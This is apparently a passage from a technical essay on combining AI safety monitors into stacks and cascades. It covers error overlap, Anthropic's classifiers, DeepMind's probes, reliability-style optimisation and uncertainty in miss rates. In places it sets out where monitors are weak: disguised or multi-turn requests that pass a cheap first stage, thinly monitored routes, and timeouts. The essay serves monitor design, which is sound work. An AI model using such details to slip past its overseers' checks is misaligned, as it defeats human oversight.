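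The test covered one protected model and one kind of change, from blunt wording to softer wording. Karne gave both monitors in each pair the same cut-off rank, and an unequal split of the budget might have done better. No pair included pattern rules, which may raise few false alarms and so use little of the budget. The results are good evidence against stacking these monitors with equal shares, but they don't show that other combinations would fail.

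### How overlap affects false alarms

Overlap between the layers' errors makes an any-flag stack miss more harmful cases but raise fewer false alarms. The stack misses a harmful case only if every layer misses it, which happens more often when the layers tend to miss the same cases. It raises a false alarm if at least one layer wrongly flags a harmless case, which happens less often when the layers tend to wrongly flag the same cases.

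Li (2026) proves this in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* for errors that tend to occur together, in a strict mathematical sense. In Li's example, two steps each fail 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.298. Both fail 1.67% of the time, which is 6.7 times the 0.25% expected if they were independent. At least one fails 8.33% of the time, which is only about 15% below the 9.75% expected under independence. The correlation comes from language models that classify network attacks, so safety monitors may have a different one.

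Two monitors can overlap a lot on harmful cases and very little on harmless ones, or the reverse, so a developer has to measure overlap on both. In Karne's test, pairs of monitors with thresholds set separately to a 1% false-alarm rate flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.99% if their false alarms had been independent. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard shared about half of their false alarms, so their thresholds could be slightly looser under the shared budget, but this didn't make up for the harmful prompts they both missed.

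As with joint misses, correlations between pairs of monitors are not enough to predict the false-alarm rate of a larger stack, so it is safest to count the stack's false alarms directly.

Overlap has the opposite effects under the all-must-flag rule, which matters for cascades. A harmful case gets through if any layer misses it, so it's better for the layers to miss the same cases than different ones.

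### How a cascade works

In a cascade, a first stage that is cheap to run checks every case and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive second stage, which makes the final decision. Since the first stage doesn't block cases itself, the developer can set its threshold loosely without interrupting many harmless users. The cascade can't flag more harmless cases than the second stage would if it checked every case.

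Both stages have to catch a harmful case, so:

cascade's recall = share of harmful cases escalated × share of those that the second stage flags

If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful cases and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 88.2%. If the second stage would instead flag 90% of all harmful cases, the cascade would catch at most 90%, and only if the second stage would also have missed every harmful case that the first did not escalate. Two similar models may therefore work well as a cascade even if they make a poor any-flag pair.

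The cost per case is:

cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of resources per case and the second uses 3 but reads only 10% of cases. The average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per case, compared with 3 for running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of that average, so escalating fewer cases could save at most 23%. Any larger saving has to come from a first stage that uses fewer resources.

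The overlap between the two stages' misses can't be measured from a cascade's logs, because the second stage never receives the cases the first one passes. If an analyst records those cases as missed by both, the stages will appear to fail together even if the second would have caught every one. Li found a similar problem in an earlier design, where the second step's labels were the first's under new names, which pushed their correlation close to 1. With separate labels, the correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.78. To measure the overlap, the developer has to run both stages on every test case.

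### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much a cascade can save. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version published in 2025, which used separate input and output classifiers, increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use.

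Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in the January 2026 successor paper. The first was an updated input-and-output system, and the second replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. The third was a cascade of two exchange classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second and using about a third of the compute. The fourth, which they call production grade, used an activation probe as the first stage.

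Paid attackers tried to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. The paper counts an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
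| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production grade, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The second stage of the classifier cascade read about 10% of traffic, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total cost, as in the example. The cascade reduced cost by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, although the newer second-stage classifier alone would have reduced it by a factor of three.

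Replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of the remaining computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. The production system's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the probe's computation is counted as zero and the second stage still uses 3 units, the total is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, about an eighth of 1.3. This matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

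The production system also averages scores, weighting the probe 55% and the second-stage classifier 45% for escalated exchanges. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, averaging the probe with a small classifier worked better than either alone and better than averaging two classifiers, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary prompts. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

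Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which usually exaggerates the benefit, but equal weights worked almost as well. The gain is larger than for most of Karne's pairs, perhaps because Anthropic trained both monitors for the same narrow kind of harm and both were already strong. Karne combined general-purpose monitors that struggled with the requests in the test.

The savings are clearer than the gains in security. The production system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, about 5 per million queries compared with 19 for the oldest design, but that figure is based on a single vulnerability. If the two systems had the same true rate, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities in the production system. The tests also used different questions, rewards and protected models.

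Other evidence suggests the production system was hard to defeat. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a way to make it answer all eight questions in half as much detail as the unprotected model. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the classifier cascade either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

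The refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% are not directly comparable because the systems were tested on different traffic. Within the 2026 paper, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the classifier cascade's rate was lower still. The production system used much less compute than that cascade but refused more than a third more requests.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built a different kind of cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe passes cases that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and sends only the cases in between to a language model. The probe can therefore flag an obvious attack on its own, which avoids some of the misses that occur when both stages must flag a case.

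The thresholds were chosen by weighting each kind of error rather than by fixing a false-alarm budget. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A one-point rise in false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as a ten-point rise in misses. A developer who cares more about misses would choose different thresholds and might prefer a different system.

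With these weights, a cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade of the probe and Flash can have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The improvement in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars were wide, but the saving is much more certain because Flash processed so few cases.

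The probes were less reliable on inputs unlike their training examples. This table compares Kramár and colleagues' selected probe with Flash and a simple linear probe.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses: short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Misses: attacks inside very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
| Misses: attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
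| Misses: requests with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Misses: requests newly disguised by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |

The simple probe averages its scores across the whole input, so a short attack in a very long document hardly changes the average. The selected probe averages over short stretches and uses the highest average, which largely solved the problem without any long training examples. Training another probe on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

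A better design helped much less with conversations and disguised requests. The selected probe missed about twice as many of these as Flash did. If the probe confidently passes such a request, the cascade never sends it to Flash, so Flash can't catch it. The cascade's overall error is a weighted average across all these kinds of case, so it could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The test set for a cascade should therefore include attacks designed to get a confident "harmless" verdict from the first stage.

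### When another layer makes a stack worse

An added layer can do harm even if the whole stack stays within its false-alarm budget, most simply by adding delay. Three checks that take 0.2, 0.3 and 1 second need 1.5 seconds in sequence or 1 second in parallel. If the service stops waiting after 0.8 seconds and lets the request through, the slowest check catches nothing, however accurate it is. If the service blocks the request instead, every timeout on a harmless request becomes a false alarm.

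A new layer can also introduce a fault that disables the others. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, makes a well-known version of this argument in discussing whether adding guards makes nuclear sites safer. Each new guard might stop a thief, but might also help one get past the other guards. An AI monitor could similarly disable other monitors by overloading a gateway they share.

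Suppose each layer independently misses 10% of harmful cases and also has a 0.5% chance, on any case, of causing a fault that makes the whole stack miss it. Two layers would miss 2.0% of harmful cases and three would miss 1.6%, but adding a fourth would raise the rate back to 2.0%. If the chance of a fault were only 0.05%, a fourth layer would still help, but a fifth wouldn't.

In response to arguments of this kind, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) argued in *On the Value of Redundancy Subject to Common-Cause Failures* that shared failures don't make redundancy worthless in general. They worked out how its value depends on how common those failures are. The example above supports them, since the best number of layers changes with the fault rate. Developers can also reduce that rate by running layers on separate servers and testing what happens when one stops. Sagan's argument is therefore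 a good reason to look for faults a new layer could introduce, but a weak reason to avoid layers altogether.

Sagan's other two concerns are about people. Guards may be less careful if they expect someone else to catch what they miss, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. With AI systems, a reviewer might approve a doubtful action because another check follows, or a company might release a more dangerous capability because its stack has another monitor. Karne warns that stacking monitors with the same weakness can create "a false sense of security".

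The first effect doesn't have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 10% of harmful cases. If knowing about each other raised each reviewer's miss rate above about 32%, two reviewers who err independently would together miss more than 10%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is just over 10%. If each one's miss rate rose only to 20%, they would together miss 4%, so a second reviewer can be worthwhile even if both become less careful.

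A developer can measure this by putting known harmful cases into the review queue and telling only some reviewers that another check follows. If those reviewers miss more of the cases, the developer should use their higher miss rate when estimating what the stack will catch.

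## Searching for the best sets by reliability and cost

Ten candidate layers can form 1,023 different stacks, and most of those cost more than some other stack without missing fewer harmful cases. Reliability engineers have methods for finding the few stacks worth considering, but these need some changes to suit AI monitors, mainly because different monitors miss some of the same cases.

### The redundancy allocation problem

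*A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* describes a system as a series of subsystems, all of which must work. Each subsystem contains several components in parallel and works if at least one of them does. If subsystem i has nᵢ components that each work with probability rᵢ, and failures are independent, then:

system reliability = product over all subsystems of 1 − (1 − rᵢ)^nᵢ

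The designer chooses each nᵢ and rᵢ to get the highest reliability at the lowest cost, within limits on weight and volume.

Fyffe, Hines and Lee published the best-known test case in 1968. It has 14 subsystems, a choice of three or four types of component for each, and limits on total cost and weight. Engineers still use it to compare methods. *A New Model for Multi-Objective Redundancy Allocation Problem with Non-Identical Components* (Gholinezhad and Zeinal-Hamadani, 2026) lists the best earlier results for one weight limit. When all the components run at once, the best design has a reliability of 0.97. Later designs reached 0.986 by keeping spares switched off until a running component failed, so that the spares didn't wear out. Designs that combined running and switched-off spares reached 0.992.

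Switched-off spares can't improve AI monitoring much. A spare pump can start when a sensor detects that the first pump has stopped, but a monitor gives no sign that it has missed a harmful case. A spare monitor can take over from one that has crashed, but it has to judge the same cases as another monitor to catch that monitor's misses.

Identical copies are also less useful than in hardware, because two copies of a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same input will miss the same cases. For most layers, the developer therefore decides only whether to include one, not how many copies to run.

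### Dividing monitors between routes to harm

In an AI stack, each route to harm, such as the user's message or a document that the model retrieves, corresponds to a subsystem. The routes are in series because the stack fails if harm gets through on any of them. The monitors on each route are in parallel.

Suppose a developer has two routes to protect and can afford four monitors. Each monitor reads one route and catches 90% of the harmful cases on it, and misses are independent. With two monitors on each route, reliability is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980. With three on one route and one on the other, it falls to 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.899. Putting all four on one route leaves the other open, so reliability is zero.

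These figures give the probability of stopping an attacker who tries each route once. The share of harmful cases that the stack stops depends on how many arrive by each route. If 95% of harmful cases arrived by the first route, the 3-1 split would miss about 0.6% of all harmful cases (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%), while the 2-2 split would miss 1%. The 3-1 split misses fewer whenever the first route carries more than about 91% of the harmful cases.

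That advantage may not last once attackers adapt. If they discover that the second route has only one monitor, they can send everything that way, and the 3-1 split will miss 10%. The 2-2 split still misses 1% on either route. For severe harms, it therefore makes sense to compare stacks by their weakest route as well as by their average.

### Dominated stacks and the Pareto front

One stack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of stacks that no other stack dominates. Switching from one stack on the front to another makes at least one measure worse, unless the two are tied on every measure.

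In the 1968 test case, the best earlier design had a reliability of 0.99233 and cost 116 units. Gholinezhad and Zeinal-Hamadani found a design that dominates it, with a reliability of 0.99247 and a cost of 114. They also found one with a reliability of 0.99266, which doesn't dominate the earlier design because it costs 118. Both new designs are on the front they found, so a designer choosing between them must decide whether the extra reliability is worth four more units.

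They argue that earlier researchers missed such designs because they maximised reliability alone and treated cost as a limit. Such a search does not favour the cheaper of two designs within the limit.

### Counting the misses of every set

The product formula is a poor way to rank AI stacks because it assumes that layers miss independently. A developer can instead run every candidate layer on every test case and record the verdicts in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each layer. To find a set's joint misses, the developer counts the harmful cases that every layer in the set passed. The set's false alarms under the any-flag rule are the harmless cases that at least one layer flagged.

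Ten candidates give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, including the empty one, and a computer can count each set's misses almost instantly. If each layer could also run at any of five thresholds, there would be 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possibilities, which a laptop could still check in minutes. The developer then removes the sets that exceed the false-alarm budget, followed by any remaining set that another dominates.

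Discarding individual layers before this step could rule out the best stack. Yeh (2022), in *A BAT-based Exact-Solution Algorithm for the Series-Parallel Redundancy Allocation Problem*, shortens the search by discarding dominated options within each subsystem. This is safe when failures are independent, because an option that is less reliable, heavier and more expensive than another can't improve the system. When misses overlap, a layer that looks worse on every measure may still catch cases that better layers miss, as the crude list of 50 patterns did in Yang's test of rules and judge models.

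The set that scores best out of 1,024 usually does so partly by luck. The developer should therefore keep some test cases out of the search and use them to recount the misses of each set on the Pareto front. The developer should still assemble the few best sets in full and test them against attackers.

### A worked example with rules and judges

Yang's counts for agent actions are detailed enough to build most of a front. The stacks combine one rule layer with up to four judges: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and a judge from OpenAI. Cost is the number of judge calls per action, and the rules count as zero because they only match text patterns. A request for human review counts as a miss. Each row of the table gives the best stack of its kind.

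| Stack | Judge calls | Misses in 560 harmful actions | Miss rate | Stack that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0 | 78 | 13.9% | None |
| One judge (OpenAI) | 1 | 55 | 9.8% | Rules and Opus |
| Rules and Opus | 1 | 7 | 1.3% | None |
| Two judges (OpenAI and Opus) | 2 | 27 | 4.8% | Rules and Opus |
| Three judges | 3 | 19 | 3.4% | Rules and Opus |
| Rules and three judges | 3 | 2 | 0.4% | None known |
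| Four judges | 4 | 19 | 3.4% | Rules and Opus |
| Rules and four judges | 4 | 2 | 0.4% | Rules and three judges |

Four judges without the rules miss almost three times as many harmful actions as the rules with Opus, and use four times as many calls. The stack with all five layers is also a poor choice, since one of the stacks with one fewer judge misses no more harmful actions. The paper doesn't list the number of misses for the rules with three judges, but it follows from other counts. The four groups of three judges miss 19, 22, 25 and 32 harmful actions, and the rules catch all but 2, 3, 3 and 4 of those, respectively.

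The front is incomplete because the paper gives no counts for six of the 31 possible stacks, those that combine the rules with two judges. The best of these six misses at most 7 harmful actions, because the rules and Opus together miss 7 and adding a judge never adds misses. It misses at least 2, because all five layers together miss 2. If it missed only 2, it would dominate the stack with three judges. Yang has published every layer's verdict on every action, so a developer could calculate the missing counts.

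The number of judge calls is also a crude measure of cost, since a call to Haiku usually costs less than a call to Opus. With real prices, the rules and Haiku might join the front, although they miss 14 harmful actions. Skipping the remaining judges once one has flagged an action would save little in normal use, because nearly all actions are harmless and every judge has to pass them.

#### Adding false alarms

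The rules look free only because the table leaves out false alarms. Of the 379 harmless actions, Opus flagged 16, Haiku 18 and Sonnet 4. The paper reports the rules' false alarms for only 246 of those actions, and they flagged 17 (about 7%). Opus also flagged at most one of those 17, so together the rules and Opus flagged between 17 and 33 of the 246 actions (7% to 13%).

Adding false alarms as a third measure puts more stacks on the front. Sonnet alone missed 107 harmful actions, but no stack with published false-alarm counts dominates it, because it flagged only about 1% of the harmless actions. Opus alone still dominates Haiku alone, with fewer misses (61 versus 76) and slightly fewer false alarms. The published figures don't show whether the rules and Opus still dominate the four judges, because that depends on how many harmless actions each whole stack flags.

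A limit on false alarms could change which stack a developer chooses. The 17 false alarms are at least 4.5% of the 379 harmless actions, so a developer who allowed only 1% on actions like these couldn't use any stack containing the rules until someone made the rules more precise.

#### Human review and different kinds of action

The front has fewer stacks on it if a person must approve doubtful actions before they run, because sending a harmful action for review then counts as catching it. The rules and the OpenAI judge would miss only 2 harmful actions with one call each. No larger stack misses fewer on this test, so paying for more judges would not help. However, the OpenAI judge sends actions for review more often than the other judges, which would mean more work for the reviewers, including on any harmless actions it sent them.

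The best judge to pair with the rules also depends on the kind of action. If we again count review requests as misses, the rules and the OpenAI judge together missed 3 of 344 harmful actions on the set that Yang had used to patch the rules, while the rules and Opus missed 6. On the unfamiliar set, which included cloud services, the pair with the OpenAI judge missed 7 of 87 and the pair with Opus missed 1.

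A developer whose agents mostly manage cloud services therefore has some reason to choose Opus, even if the OpenAI judge did better on familiar work. The reason isn't strong, because the counts are small and an older version of Opus gave most of the verdicts on the unfamiliar set. Still, a single front for all the actions would hide the difference, and calculating one for each kind of case takes almost no extra work once the table of verdicts exists.

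### Choosing one stack from the front

Given a target miss rate, the developer can choose the cheapest stack on the front that meets it. In the worked example, the rules and Opus would meet a 2% target but narrowly fail a 1% target, which the rules and three judges would meet. These comparisons take the measured miss rates at face value, but the rates are uncertain because they are based on so few misses.

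If several stacks meet the target, the developer can calculate the cost per leak prevented for each further step along the front. Suppose the miss rates in the table applied to the service from the earlier example, which receives 10 million requests a month, 100 of them harmful, and pays $0.002 for each judge call. Adding Opus to the rules would cost $20,000 a month and prevent about 13 leaks, or roughly $1,600 per leak. Moving from one judge to three would cost another $40,000 a month and prevent about 0.9 more leaks, or roughly $45,000 per leak. The people responsible can then decide whether preventing such a leak is worth $45,000.

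#### Weighted sums and cost limits

Another common method gives each measure a weight, adds the weighted measures and chooses the stack with the lowest total. This method requires setting a price for leaks, and it cannot select some of the stacks on the front, whatever the weights.

Suppose the best stack of the rules and two judges missed 5 harmful actions. It would be on the front, between the rules with Opus (one call, 7 misses) and the rules with three judges (three calls, 2 misses). If each miss counts as w calls, the totals for the three stacks, in order of calls, are 1 + 7w, 2 + 5w and 3 + 2w. The first total is lower than the second if w is below 1/2, and the third is lower than the second if w is above 1/3. Every value of w meets at least one of these conditions, so the middle stack never has the lowest total.

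A cost limit avoids this problem. If the developer allows at most two calls and asks for the fewest misses, the search selects the middle stack. The developer can find every stack on the front by repeating the search with different limits. If two stacks tie on misses, the search should select the one that uses fewer calls.

#### The stack nearest to the ideal

Some engineers use a formula to choose a point on the front. Gholinezhad and Zeinal-Hamadani rescale cost and unreliability so that each runs from 0 at its best value on the front to 1 at its worst. They then choose the design nearest to the point where both are 0, an ideal that no real design reaches.

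On the 1968 test case, this rule selected a design with a reliability of 0.763, which would fail almost a quarter of the time. The front also included a design with a reliability of 0.993 for just over twice the cost. The rule selected the weaker design because the front extended down to a reliability of 0.005, and on that scale the difference between 0.763 and 0.993 looks small. If we remove every design below 0.94 and reapply the rule to the others listed in the paper, it selects one with a reliability of 0.976.

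The result therefore depends heavily on the worst designs still on the list, even though nobody would use them. A developer should remove every stack that fails to meet the target before using a rule like this. Even then, the rule gives equal weight to the full range of cost and the full range of misses.

### When there are too many sets to count

Every extra candidate doubles the number of sets. Twenty candidates give about a million sets, which are easy to check, but if each candidate also has five possible thresholds, there are about 3.7 quadrillion. Yeh (2021), in *Novel General Active Reliability Redundancy Allocation Problems and Algorithm*, divides redundancy allocation methods roughly by problem size, with exact methods for small problems, heuristics for medium ones, and search methods such as genetic algorithms for large ones.

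#### Greedy selection

The simplest heuristic is greedy selection. The developer starts with the layer that catches the most harmful cases, then repeatedly adds the layer that catches the most of the cases still missed. Choosing five layers from twenty candidates this way takes only 90 comparisons.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedily chosen set of k layers catches at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k as many harmful cases as the best possible set of k. That fraction is 75% for two layers and never falls below about 63%. The guarantee is weak for safety purposes because it limits the shortfall in catches rather than the increase in misses. If the best pair missed 1% of harmful cases, the guarantee would still allow the greedy pair to miss about 26%.

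In Yang's counts, greedy selection does much better than its guarantee but doesn't find the best pair. It first picks the OpenAI judge, which has the fewest misses alone, and then adds the rules, which reduce misses the most. That pair misses 10 harmful actions, while the best pair, the rules and Opus, misses 7. The greedy pair catches 99.5% as many harmful actions as the best pair but has 43% more misses.

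The guarantee also assumes that all layers cost the same and that adding one never reduces what the stack catches, so it doesn't apply under a shared false-alarm budget.

#### Exact methods

Exact methods find the best design without checking every possibility separately. For example, Yeh's method for the 1968 test case lists only how many components of each type to use, because the order of parallel components makes no difference. If each subsystem may hold up to eight components, this gives about 10³⁴ designs, compared with about 10⁷² when listing which type goes in each position. The method then discards dominated options and drops any partly completed design that would exceed the cost or weight limit even with the cheapest and lightest remaining parts.

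The method solved the test case within 60 seconds, or within 8 seconds when it started from a reliability figure that another method had already reached. Yeh points out that before this, nobody knew how close the approximate methods had come to the best designs with up to eight components per subsystem.

A search for AI stacks can use similar shortcuts. Under the any-flag rule with fixed thresholds, adding a layer never increases misses or reduces false alarms. If a partly chosen set already exceeds the false-alarm budget, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. If a partly chosen set would miss too many cases even with every undecided layer added, the search can skip all the ways of completing it.

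These shortcuts never remove the best stack, but they may not save enough time, because redundancy allocation is NP-hard and no known method solves every large case quickly. Even an exact search guarantees the best stack only for the test cases in the table.

#### Genetic algorithms

Genetic algorithms suit problems too large for an exact search. Gholinezhad and Zeinal-Hamadani use NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that searches for a whole Pareto front at once. It starts with a population of random designs. It ranks first the designs that no other design dominates, then sets those aside and ranks the rest in the same way. Among designs of equal rank, it gives priority to those with few close neighbours, which keeps the front spread out. It creates new designs by combining parts of good ones and making random changes, then keeps the best of the old and new designs for the next round.

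For an AI stack, a design would be a list of the layers that are switched on, with a threshold for each. The search must also handle stacks that exceed the false-alarm budget. Rejecting them can slow the search, because good stacks are often just inside a limit and may be found by making a small change to a stack just outside it. Yeh instead lowers the score of designs that exceed a limit. In one example, a design with a reliability of 0.9316 weighed 30.9 units against a limit of 30, so its score fell to 0.8525. The developer then has to remove any stack still over the limit at the end of the search.

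None of the designs that NSGA-II keeps dominates another, but a better design may exist that it didn't find. Gholinezhad and Zeinal-Hamadani ran it five times on a larger problem, with 15 subsystems and ten types of component for each. The most reliable design on the front reported from one run had a reliability of 0.9985001 and cost 232 units. Another run found a design that dominates it, with a reliability of 0.998501 and a cost of 220 units.

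The similarity of the five fronts suggests that the starting population had little effect. They also take it as evidence that the method is robust, but all five runs could have missed the same better designs. A developer who uses a genetic algorithm should run it several times, combine the results and remove the dominated stacks. Running it on a group of layers small enough to check every set would also show how often it misses the true front.

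## How uncertain reliability estimates change the choice

A search over a table of verdicts treats every measured miss rate as the true one. When some rates are much less certain than others, the stack with the lowest estimated miss rate may not be the best choice, and different ways of allowing for the uncertainty can lead to different choices.

Suppose a developer has two candidate monitors, J and N. J is a judge model with a long test record, and it misses 6% of harmful cases. N is new and has had little testing. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that N misses 2% and a 30% chance that it misses 12%, so N's expected miss rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%.

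### Choosing between N and J

If the developer can run only one monitor, the choice depends on how they weigh the two possibilities for N. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice. Choosing J has a regret of 4 percentage points if N misses 2%, and choosing N has a regret of 6 points if N misses 12%.

| Choice | Miss rate if N is good | Miss rate if N is poor | Average | Largest regret |
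|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2% | 12% | 5% | 6 points |
| J | 6% | 6% | 6% | 4 points |

A developer who wants the fewest misses on average chooses N, while one who compares worst cases chooses J, which never misses more than 6%. The minimax regret rule, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, also leads to J.

The two cautious rules ignore how likely each possibility is. If the chance that N is poor fell from 30% to 1%, N's average miss rate would be 2.1%, about a third of J's, yet both rules would still lead to choosing J. Averaging takes these probabilities into account, but the developer may have little basis for estimating them. If the chance that N is poor were 40% instead of 30%, N and J would have the same average miss rate.

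The developer could also send a random 40% of the traffic to N and the rest to J, which gives a miss rate of 4.4% if N is good and 8.4% if it is poor. Both figures are 2.4 points higher than the better monitor's in each case, so the largest regret falls from 4 points to 2.4. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that random choices of this kind correspond to a simplified version of the usual regret problem, one that computers can generally solve faster. Running both monitors on every case would catch far more harm, so splitting the traffic makes sense only when the developer can't do that.

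### Why two monitors of type N are worse than they look

Suppose the developer can run two monitors under the any-flag rule, and that every pair raises the same number of false alarms. The pair N+N consists of two separately trained monitors of the new type. They have the same unknown true miss rate and, given that rate, miss cases independently. J+J is a similar pair of the established type.

| Pair | Using N's 5% average | If N is good | If N is poor | True average |
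|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+N | 0.25% | 0.04% | 1.44% | 0.46% |
| N+J | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| J+J | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

N's miss rate is either 2%, with probability 0.7, or 12%, with probability 0.3. The correct average miss rate for N+N is therefore 0.7 × 0.04% + 0.3 × 1.44% = 0.46%, which ranks the pair last. Multiplying the average rates instead gives 5% × 5% = 0.25%, which wrongly ranks it first.

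If q is N's unknown miss rate, the average joint miss rate of two monitors that share it is the average of q², and:

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance measures how far q tends to be from its average. For N it is 0.7 × 0.03² + 0.3 × 0.07² = 0.0021, and adding this to 0.05² gives 0.0046, or 0.46%. The joint miss rate of N+J contains q only once, so multiplying the averages gives the right answer. Combining the two types hedges against the uncertainty, because if N turns out to be poor, J is still as good as the developer expected.

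The ranking of the pairs changes only if the uncertainty is large enough. N's standard deviation is about 4.6 percentage points. If N's average stayed at 5%, N+N would be the best pair if the standard deviation were below about 2.2 points and the worst if it were above about 3.3.

The effect grows with more monitors. Three monitors of type N seem to miss 0.0125% of cases but actually miss 0.052% on average, about four times as many. The best set of three is one N and two of type J, which misses 0.018%.

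Measuring the miss correlation would not reveal this problem, because N's two monitors miss cases independently (φ is zero) whether their miss rate is 2% or 12%. The developer's uncertainty about that rate applies to both monitors. The arithmetic is the same as when some cases are hard for both, but the consequences differ. If 30% of cases were hard and each monitor missed 12% of those and 2% of the rest, the pair would certainly miss 0.46% of all cases. Here the pair will miss either 0.04% or 1.44%, and testing N could show which.

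Nuclear engineers call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) explains that analysts often estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data, so an error in the data affects all of them. Analysts who ignore the correlation underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty about it. They may also drop a combination of failures from the analysis because it looks too rare to matter.

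In complete studies of nuclear plants, the effect has usually been very small. Choi gives two reasons: many different kinds of failure contribute to the total risk, and data from the plant itself replace some of the shared estimates. Neither reason applies much to a developer who uses several monitors of type N, because harm gets past an any-flag stack in only one way, when every monitor misses it, and a new monitor has little data of its own. Choi also cites guidance that lets analysts use simple point estimates when the most important combinations don't contain components with shared estimates, as is the case for N+J.

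The estimates for different types of monitor can also be wrong in the same direction, for example if the developer tested N and J with the same unreliable labels. Suppose J's true miss rate is 5% if N is good and 8.3% if N is poor, which still averages 6%. N+J then misses 0.37% on average and J+J misses 0.38%, so mixing the types has almost no advantage.

### Rules that use probabilities

Reliability engineers have developed many methods for choosing designs under this kind of uncertainty. Applied to the three pairs, they don't agree.

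| Method | What the developer must supply | Pair selected |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | One miss rate per monitor | N+N |
| Lowest average | Probabilities of the possible rates | N+J |
| Mean and variance | Probabilities, and a weight for uncertainty | N+J or J+J |
| 90th percentile | Probabilities, and the choice of percentile | J+J |
| Coefficient of variation | Probabilities, and a maximum average of 1% | J+J |
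| Worst case | Highest and lowest rates | J+J |
| Minimax regret | Highest and lowest rates | J+J |
| Distributionally robust average | Average, highest and lowest rates | N+J |
| Fuzzy numbers reduced to 5% for N | Experts' judgements | N+N |

Coit, Jin and Wattanapongsakorn (2004), in *System optimization with component reliability estimation uncertainty*, maximise a system's estimated reliability and minimise the variance of that estimate as separate objectives, then present the designs on the Pareto front. They tested the method on an invented system and on a fault-tolerant computer system for voice recognition, and found that allowing for uncertainty led to significantly different designs.

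In the example, N+N is not on the Pareto front, because both other pairs have a lower average miss rate and less uncertainty. N+J has the lowest average, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. J+J's average is 0.06 points higher, but it has no uncertainty. If a developer scores each pair by adding a weight times the standard deviation to the average, J+J has a lower score than N+J only when the weight is above about 0.22.

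Coit and Zio (2018), in *The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization*, recommend considering both objectives. They argue that maximising average reliability may not be enough when designers need to avoid very uncertain systems, and that many would accept a slightly lower average for more certainty. That preference is reasonable, but variance is a crude way to express it because it penalises better-than-expected results as much as worse ones. For example, a monitor with a 90% chance of missing 6% and a 10% chance of missing 1% is never worse than J. But its miss rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a developer who gave variance enough weight would choose J.

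Each added objective also makes the choice harder by putting more designs on the front. *Solution of stochastic multi-objective system design problems* describes a front with more than 1,000 designs. In its method, the decision-maker only has to rank the objectives by importance, not invent exact weights. The method then draws many random sets of weights that fit the ranking and records which designs come out best most often. The result still depends on how the method draws the weights.

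#### Pessimistic percentiles

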